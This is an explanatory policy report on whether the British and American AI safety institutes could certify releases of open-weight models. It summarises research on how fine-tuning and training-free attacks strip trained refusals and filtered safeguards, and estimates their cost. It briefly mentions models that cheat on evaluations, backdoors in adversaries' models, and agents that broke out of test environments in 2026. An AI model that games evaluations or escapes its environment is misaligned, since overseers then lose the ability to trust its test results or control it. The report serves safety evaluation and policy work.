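# AI safety and security institutes as certifiers of model releases

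## The institutes, and the releases they might certify

AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since joined them in an international network. Most institutes have no regulatory power. They test models with the consent of the developers (the companies or groups that train and release them) and report to the developer, their own government and sometimes the public. A certifier goes further by formally stating, as a third party, that a product meets a specified requirement. Could the institutes certify that an AI model is fit for release?

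Suppose a developer wants to release a new model for anyone to download. The model has considerable knowledge of virology and can write working attack software. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests in both fields, and says the refusals will hold even if someone trains it further. The developer has a financial interest in this claim, most users could not check it, and some of the people most eager to test it after release will hope it is false. A government institute seems the natural candidate to vouch for the claim, because it sells no models, employs people whose job is to attack safeguards, and can consult colleagues with secret knowledge of weapons.

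### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set by training. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. In a hosted service, such as a chatbot website, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send text in and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and change them.

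A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. A hosted service can combine the model's trained refusals with separate filters that read requests and answers, and with staff who look for suspicious accounts and close them. If a filter fails, the developer can patch it. Once the weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those in the weights, mostly the refusals. A developer can ship a filter along with the model, but the user can delete it. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. The general press now covers these weaknesses, as in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

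Then there is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same sort, on a smaller set of examples that whoever holds the weights gets to choose. In its simplest form, each step replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D),$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $L$ measures how badly the model reproduces them, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers commonly instil refusals by a procedure like this one, with a $D$ full of refusals. An attacker can run it again with a $D$ full of helpful answers. The attacker also has the easier job. The virology came from the original training, at great expense, and it is still in the weights; only the habit of refusing has to go.

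Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive fine-tuning and other deliberate changes to the model. Developers can try for it by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who strips away the refusals uncovers little, or by training the model in ways that make later fine-tuning slow and damaging. It has to be a matter of degree, because a rich enough attacker could always train the missing knowledge back in. "Our safeguards resist fine-tuning" is therefore an unfinished sentence. To finish it, the developer has to name a budget $B$ of money, data and skill, a measure $H$ of harmful ability, and a ceiling $\tau$. The claim is then that

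$$\max_{a \in A(B)} H(a(\theta)) \le \tau,$$

where $A(B)$ contains every modification that an attacker could afford within the budget. A tester who tries thirty attacks learns the largest value of $H$ among those thirty, and that is only a lower bound on the maximum. The developer's claim concerns an upper bound. More failed attacks make the claim more believable without ever proving it, and after publication things get worse for the claim, since computing gets cheaper and people think up new attacks on weights that the developer can no longer change.

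All this matters more because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. If those lags hold, an institute that finds a capability in a hosted model this winter should expect it in a downloadable one by next summer. The leading open-weight developer is Chinese, so a British or American institute cannot count on it to seek a certificate.

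### How the British and American institutes came about

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. That November ministers made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first three jobs were evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The evaluations would cover misuse (cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion), harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of a system. Open-source systems were in scope from the start.

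The government said explicitly that the institute is not a regulator, that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. Some of this caution was technical. The government warned that evaluations might neither find the limits of a model's capabilities nor assure anyone that its safeguards work. Changing the law would not remove this difficulty, which applies directly to any claim that a model resists tampering.

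Yet the UK government's argument for having an institute comes close to an argument for having a certifier. It said that companies were doing most evaluations of advanced models in-house, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also said that only the state could test for some dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Among the tools the institute might one day build, the government listed methods to verify compliance with the regulatory frameworks of the UK or other countries. In 2023, ministers seem to have pictured an institute that would develop tests for rules set by others.

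The present name dates from 24 February 2025, when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the team would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere in the department. Kyle presented these as the priorities the institute had always had. That doesn't quite fit the founding paper, which includes biased outputs and discrimination among the first topics for evaluation. The narrower focus probably helps a would-be certifier, because it is hard to determine whether a model gives real assistance to someone making a nerve agent, but far harder to determine whether the model is good for society. Kyle also promised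 that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

The American body began, also in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His tone was quite unlike the British one. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, then declared, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

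The same statement contains CAISI's mandate. The center is the main point of contact in government for companies that want their commercial systems tested. It has these tasks:

- It writes guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Here it concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and from chemical weapons.
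- It compares American systems with those of adversaries, follows the adoption of foreign systems, and looks for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models.
- It works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

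The evaluations on that list could give a certifier evidence, but none of the tasks amounts to approving a release, and neither institute has legal power to permit or stop one. The last task fits poorly with certifying releases, because a center that argues against regulation abroad would need some care in explaining a release requirement at home.

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) between late July and mid-October 2026, probably because of a September executive order. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not date the change. NIST still used the old name on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The new name had appeared by 12 October, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White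 House* (2026), and NIST was using it in a dated announcement by 24 November. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed the executive order, which was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", on 29 September. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must now write "super intelligence" and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

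The center's work stayed the same when its name changed. NIST lists the same tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Much of the center's published record uses the name CAISI, and this report does too for every date after June 2025.

Other governments have taken up the idea. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 agreed to link the institutes of the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Countries apparently did not need a finished institute to join, since Germany's is new. China, home of the strongest open-weight models, is not among them.

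### What an institute produces today

Some of the institutes' findings are private. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before their public release, works with the companies on safety and security, and says it can support their "safety-related decisions". A developer can choose whether to act on such findings before launch. Doing so may well improve safeguards, but someone who later downloads the model cannot rely on a report that only the developer has read.

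Published assessments, several of which cover Chinese open-weight models, are closer to what a certifier would issue. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and has also assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the July assessment of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series that now leads Raschka's comparison. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how often a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. The institutes charted success rates for Kimi K3 and other models, with 95% confidence intervals.

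A chart like that ranks models by cyber capability. To certify a model, somebody would also have to set the success rate at which release becomes unacceptable. But capability scores may be more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, it is prudent to assume that someone will remove them, and then the danger depends on what the model can do. The bigger weakness is timing, because an assessment published after the weights are released can warn governments and users but can't prevent the release.

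UK AISI also releases many of its testing tools for free, including Inspect, software for running evaluations, so that outside researchers can use and build on them. It publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and technical papers. It also studies how well current safeguards prevent misuse, which is the part of its programme closest to the claim in the opening example. CAISI researches testing too. It has written on its blog about models that cheat on evaluations, which is a serious problem for any certifier that relies on test scores as evidence.

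Much of the rest is guidance and standards, particularly on the American side. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for public comment on guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task, such as a laboratory procedure, with a model than without it. Uplift may be the most important quantity for a certificate about misuse, and the American guidance on measuring it is still a first public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. CAISI has also started work on standards for AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the aim is for agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with one another. A further report, NIST AI 800-4, describes current practices and difficulties, based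 on workshops with practitioners and a literature review.

CAISI's current work comes closest to certification in government purchasing. Under a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, CAISI will support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform. A test result could help decide whether the government buys a model, but the developer could still release the model if the government declined.

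## What certifying a release would involve beyond testing a model

When CAISI tests a model for federal buyers, the buyers decide what the result means, but a certifier has to make that decision itself, in writing, on behalf of strangers. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines certification as a "third-party attestation" about an object, which may be a product, a process or even a claim. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". So a certifier attests that the object meets stated requirements, not that it is safe in general.

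### Certificates, test results and licences

ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Evaluating an AI model is testing in this sense, because the tester reports what the model did under stated conditions and does not rule on its release. "The model answered 61% of the virology questions correctly" is a complete result, even without a judgment on whether 61% is too high. A tester that also tells the developer what to fix is giving advice. A developer that vouches for its own safeguards issues what ISO/IEC call a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. An institute that accredited private laboratories would be vouching for the laboratories and not for any model.

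Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a model without an authority's permission. Legislators can make a certificate a condition of the licence, but a certificate alone does not authorise a release. ISO/IEC note that the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

A government body may not count as a "third party". ISO/IEC count anyone with a user's interest in the object being assessed as a second party, and their examples include central purchasing organisations and regulators that protect consumers. On that reading, CAISI's procurement work is second-party assessment, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no special name for a second party's attestation. An institute that tested models on behalf of the whole public could arguably be either a second or a third party. The label matters little as long as the institute has no stake in the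 model's success.

### Five parts, and how many of them exist

For a model release, certification comes down to five things:

1. A published requirement. Before any test, somebody sets out what the model must withstand and how much harmful ability is too much.
2. A test method that different testers could follow with roughly the same result.
3. A decision on whether the evidence meets the requirement, from a person or body that answers for it.
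4. A consequence for the release, such as permission, refusal or a change in who pays for harm.
5. Review when new evidence appears, with the option of suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

The consequence is the only item without a counterpart in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A certificate that changed nothing would still satisfy the definition, but few developers would seek one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, divides audits in a similar way and also leaves enforcement aside. It separates developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, which different people can do. In cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, the companies' own staff help collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it.

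The institutes are strongest on test methods. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards, and UK AISI published a template of questions to go with it. Both are recommendations to developers. They are the closest thing so far to a published requirement, but they cover how to measure a safeguard, and a requirement would also have to specify how strong the safeguard must be.

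A certifier would need to be more open than an evaluator and apply its requirements more uniformly. According to the trade association techUK (2024), UK AISI keeps the details of its methodology confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. A certifier could also keep its test questions secret, but it would have to publish what the tests cover. In its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, UK AISI also planned to concentrate its pre-deployment testing where it could add most value. This is sensible for an evaluator with limited time, but a certifier has to hold every applicant to the same requirements, including the routine ones.

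Certification also requires a decision about whether a model should be released, and the record contains less on this than on testing. In spring 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. These findings describe GPT-5.5's capabilities but do not establish whether OpenAI should have released it. The institute has worked on linking such evidence to a decision. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system's risk is acceptable. A certifier could defend a decision with such an argument, but the published example is an illustration and contains no decision about a real release.

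Legislators would have to set most of the consequences of a certification decision, since neither institute has legal power to stop a release. The institutes return to models and developers they have tested before. UK AISI has tested safeguards both before and after deployment, and NIST lists a CAISI evaluation of several DeepSeek models as well as the one of V4 Pro. But these evaluations produce new findings, and there is no standing certificate to suspend or withdraw. Withdrawing a certificate would also do little about an open-weight model, because copies already downloaded would remain available.

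### Why UK AISI won't call a model safe

The British institute's reluctance to pass judgment on models goes back to its founding paper, in which the UK government ruled out pass/fail tests and "safe" labels. Ministers hoped instead for an early warning system and research into which claims an evaluation can support.

As quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute later explained that the science is "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations. It similarly concludes that evaluations have some value for exploring what a model can do but can't settle whether the model and the products built on it are safe in real-world conditions.

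Both objections concern a very broad claim, but an ISO/IEC certificate can rest on a much narrower one. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) gives the example of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Nobody takes this to mean that the safe is unbreakable, but because the rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, a buyer can decide whether the protection is enough. The practical question is whether anyone could write and defend a similar rating for an open-weight model.

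### Why a failed attack proves so little

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's testing as showing what advanced systems "can and cannot currently do". It is harder to show what a system cannot do, because testers can never try every possible attack.

Statistics offers a partial way round this. One of NIST's recent reports, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model when they analyse results. The simplest model here treats each attack as an independent attempt with the same chance $p$ of breaking the safeguard. The chance that $n$ attempts in a row all fail is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

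$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1% per attempt. That sounds respectable. But now the developer publishes the weights, and outsiders make 1,000 attempts of their own. If the true chance is 1%, then the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996.$$

About ten would succeed on average. The table gives the same calculation for larger tests.

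| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 outside attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, not a forecast, because the true chance may be far below the bound, or zero. But a certifier who wants to assure the public with 95% confidence has to plan for the bound. To get the worst-case risk down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the rest of the world will make. Supporting one claim about one model against 1,000 outside attempts would therefore take about 58,400 test attempts, which would cost nearly $3 million even at $50 of computing each.

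For a hosted service, a 1% success rate for attacks might be tolerable, because most attackers would fail and the developer could notice the others and patch the hole. With an open-weight model, the first person to succeed can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download, so the risk depends on the chance that anyone succeeds.

Even the 1% bound is too optimistic, because it assumes that attackers draw their methods at random from the tester's list. Real attackers read the developer's paper on the safeguard, look for what it leaves out, and tell one another what nearly worked, so their thousandth attempt is more likely to succeed than their first. The tester's attempts may also be less independent than they look, since 300 small variations on one attack may amount to little more than one attempt. The estimate can also be too pessimistic, since a thousand hobbyists running the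 same downloaded script are making roughly one attempt, but no certifier could count on that.

### What happened when other people tested the safeguards

The studies of actual safeguards bear this out. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR, and its authors described it as "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". During training, TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the model stays harmless after them. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make

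$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L(a(\theta))\big]$$

small, where $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks and $L$ measures how harmful the model is once the attack $a$ has changed it. That is an average over attacks the designers chose, whereas a claim of tamper resistance concerns the maximum. Training on the average can bring the maximum down, but nothing guarantees it.

The TAR paper thanks several researchers for useful discussions, including Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, who soon afterwards led the best-known re-test. Qi and colleagues tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They attacked the developers' own released models and, as far as they could, used only the kinds of attack the developers had said they were defending against.

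Qi and colleagues tested TAR with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The protected model scored about 25% before any attack. The TAR paper had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to around 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the score of the same model without TAR. The original figures were honest and fell within the range of the new runs, but they came from runs in which the attacker was unlucky.

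The RepNoise defence also proved less robust than its first tests suggested. Its developers had reported that a model protected by it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence, at two of the three learning rates tested.

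An early version of TAR also scored above 45% without any attack when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Both defences failed when the testers fine-tuned the models on harmless material, which could hardly have taught them the missing knowledge. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models probably still had the knowledge, which is a problem for anyone trying to certify that a developer has removed it.

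They also examined the TAR paper's headline result, which was an average across 28 "adversaries". In the biological case, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data, with different settings. An average is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker, who needs only the best method.

These were small models and early defences, and Qi and colleagues credit both teams with stating their claims clearly enough to test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presented a stronger approach, and seven of its ten authors listed UK AISI as an affiliation. The team tried to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, rather than hiding it after training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats.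 The strictest filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after training. The team also measured more carefully than most. They found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

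They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the testers supplied it, as a search tool would. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. They also say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

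A follow-up paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), again with many authors from UK AISI, estimates that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, or $50. It puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. The paper's own experiments used protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as language models learn from text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Further training on the removed protein families then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, a model of three billion parameters, the computing cost between $47 and $79.

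Besides paying for computing, an attacker needs suitable training data and the knowledge to use it. Maiwald and colleagues assume the attacker has both. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, given that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet worked out how good an attacker's data needs to be. A government institute could study this better than almost anyone, because it can work with knowledge that outside researchers shouldn't have.

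Defences are still improving. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data, as a stand-in for dangerous material, and used some of the removed texts to push the model away from the subject throughout training. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo this as to undo filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further with size. For the one-billion-parameter model, the attacker needed 2.1 million tokens instead of 0.1 million. *Deep Ignorance* used over a hundred times as many in its attacks, although the models and the measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

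Trained refusals, the older kind of safeguard, still do badly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to test tamper resistance, which it says the field lacks. The researchers tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them specially hardened, with 40 trials to find the best settings for each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, after at least one of the attacks. According to a review the paper cites, research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences last several hundred.

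An attacker may not need fine-tuning to get past a model's safeguards. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which is designed so that harmful fine-tuning wrecks the model's general abilities. They used two well-known methods that involve no further training. On one set of harmful requests, an eight-billion-parameter model with SEAM went from complying 2% of the time to 73%. TAR did better, with compliance rising from 5% to 28%. The 73% somewhat overstates the attack's success, because it counts a request as successful if any of 96 settings worked, but a single setting chosen in advance still reached 58%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, likewise argues that surviving harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. A certification requirement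 that covered only fine-tuning would miss attacks like these.

At the end of 2026, a TL-15 rating for an open-weight model could truthfully cover almost nothing for trained refusals, since the attacker's budget would have to be close to zero. For knowledge that the developer filtered out, it could perhaps cover an attacker with some tens of dollars of computing and a research dataset, but no search tool. A more modest and better-supported claim is that the safeguard survives ordinary customisation by people who mean no harm. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text, and the dangerous knowledge did not come back. A certificate for this would be useful to a company that adapts models for its own staff, but would do little for someone worried about a determined attacker.

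### One model, two statements

Suppose that an institute has tested an imaginary open-weight Model M. Its evaluation finding might read:

> In March we attacked version 1.0 of Model M 300 times. Each attack used publicly available virology texts and at most $1,000 of computing. Before the attacks the model scored 26% on our virology test, where guessing scores 25%. The highest score after an attack was 34%.

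A certificate for the same model, based on the same work, might read:

> Version 1.0 of Model M meets Requirement 7. Nobody with $1,000 of computing, the skills listed in Annex A and publicly available virology texts can raise its score on our virology test above 40%. We decided this on 10 April under Method 7.2, and the institute's director is accountable for the decision. The developer may now publish the weights. This certificate covers virology only and expires after twelve months. We will withdraw it if anyone shows us an attack within these limits.

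The certificate adds several things to the test finding. One is the 40% threshold. Someone had to decide before the test how much virology is too much, and the 300 attacks could not settle that. The certificate also adds the director's name and a permission, which the institute could grant only if a law gave it the power. The hardest word to justify is "nobody", because the finding covers only the 300 attacks that took place, while the certificate covers every attack that anyone could make within the limits, including next year's. ISO/IEC terminology allows a weaker claim. It uses "verification" for confirming that claims about past events are true, and "validation" for confirming that claims about a future use are plausible. A careful drafter might therefore write "we judge it implausible that anybody can". On the published evidence, an institute would struggle to defend even that at $1,000.

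Suppose that in June a student gets Model M to 60% using $400 of rented computing and the same public texts. Everything in the finding is still true, but the certificate was wrong from the day it was issued. The institute has to withdraw it, though everyone who has downloaded Model M keeps their copy.

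## Legal power to permit or stop a release

The institute that certified Model M could withdraw the certificate in June, but it could not make the developer take the weights down. Supporters of an AI regulator for Britain stress this weakness. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie replies to people who think UK AISI already protects the public. Ritchie argues that UK AISI can't compel companies to deal with it, and that if it found a serious risk, it could only advise the developer to reduce it.

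Ritchie is writing about public protection. Turned into an argument about certification, the point would run like this:

1. A certificate of fitness for release is worth something only if models without one stay unreleased.
2. A developer will hold back a model that has failed only if somebody can force it to.
3. The institutes cannot force a developer to hold back a model.
4. Therefore the institutes cannot certify.

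Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to do anything, so the argument depends on whether a certifier needs that power.

### Certificates that work without a ban

Many private certifiers are effective without legal power to permit or stop a product's release. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, issues the TL-15 rating for safes. A manufacturer can generally sell an unrated safe, but a jeweller's insurer may refuse to cover the stock inside one, so jewellers ask for rated safes and manufacturers pay for the test. Card networks such as Visa enforce their security standard by contract, and a shop that ignores it can lose the ability to take cards. Governments can encourage certification as customers. American agencies have long had to buy independently evaluated security products for their national security systems, which gives vendors a reason to have their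 products evaluated.

A developer with no legal duty to seek a certificate will presumably seek one when

$$G > C + rL,$$

where $G$ is what the certificate brings in through extra sales and cheaper insurance, $C$ is the cost of testing and delay, $r$ is the chance of refusal and $L$ is the damage a refusal would do. Suppose that testing and delay cost $5 million, and that the developer sees a one-in-five chance of a refusal that would cost it $50 million in business. The right-hand side is then $15 million. A developer that sells a hosted model to banks might gain far more than that if the banks insisted on certificates. A developer that gives its weights away has few sales to protect, and $G$ could be close to zero. Under a licensing law, $G$ becomes the whole value of the release.

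A deeper problem with relying on customers is that some people who download an open-weight model want to misuse it and would willingly take an uncertified one, whereas the buyer of a safe wants it to resist burglars. The victims of that misuse aren't customers. Insurers could help only if developers feared large claims, and it is uncertain whether a court would hold a developer liable for what a stranger did with altered weights. The websites that host models could refuse uncertified ones, which might be the best private substitute for a ban, but this would fail if even one site abroad accepted them.

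Unlike a certifier of ordinary products, a certifier of open-weight models probably needs a legal ban on uncertified releases, though another body could enforce it. In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. The law forbids manufacturers to sell these devices without a certificate, and national authorities enforce it. An institute could certify open-weight models in the same way if legislators made the certificate a condition of release. Neither Britain nor the United States has done this.

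### Britain's promise of a statute

Ministers set up UK AISI without an Act of Parliament. They were therefore able to change its name and focus in 2025 with a written statement, and they could presumably close it in much the same way. The web page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes it as a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology.

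In its January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government agreed to keep supporting the institute and wrote that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". It also said it would consult on legislation to address critical risks from the most powerful models. The delivery date was spring 2025.

A statutory body is one set up by an Act of Parliament, and Parliament can give it as much or as little power as it likes. The government seems to have intended to give the institute little power. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. ControlAI correctly says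 the government has already promised to change the institute from an advisory to a statutory body, but the government had not promised to give it enforcement powers.

No bill appeared in spring 2025. When an MP asked Kyle in July whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers, a junior minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software but offers little help with an open-weight model, whose most worrying users will not be working in regulated settings. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026). Three weeks later, when peers debated an AI Regulation Bill, the minister pointed them to a general bill on regulating for growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

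In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by September, members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the incidents that month without proposing any power over releases (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 12 October he went further, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The same day, he told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

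Ministers have proposed two additions to that bill that relate indirectly to model releases. In August they sought power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular supplier. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that the proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, and that ministers could use the new version without publicly naming the supplier. A minister could presumably use such an order to keep a risky model out of power stations and hospitals, but the developer could still release it to everyone else.

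Ministers tabled the other addition on 19 October. It concerns AI directly, and accounts of it differ. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a power to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the clause could hardly have given anyone a working power by December. If Smith is right, this would be the closest thing Britain has to compulsory testing. But on Smith's reading, the bill covers a developer as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre uses its model,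 which for an open-weight model will usually be after release.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the position in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for "irreversible release", a description that fits open-weight models. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

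On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He worried that Britain would pass the law and then lose the models. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

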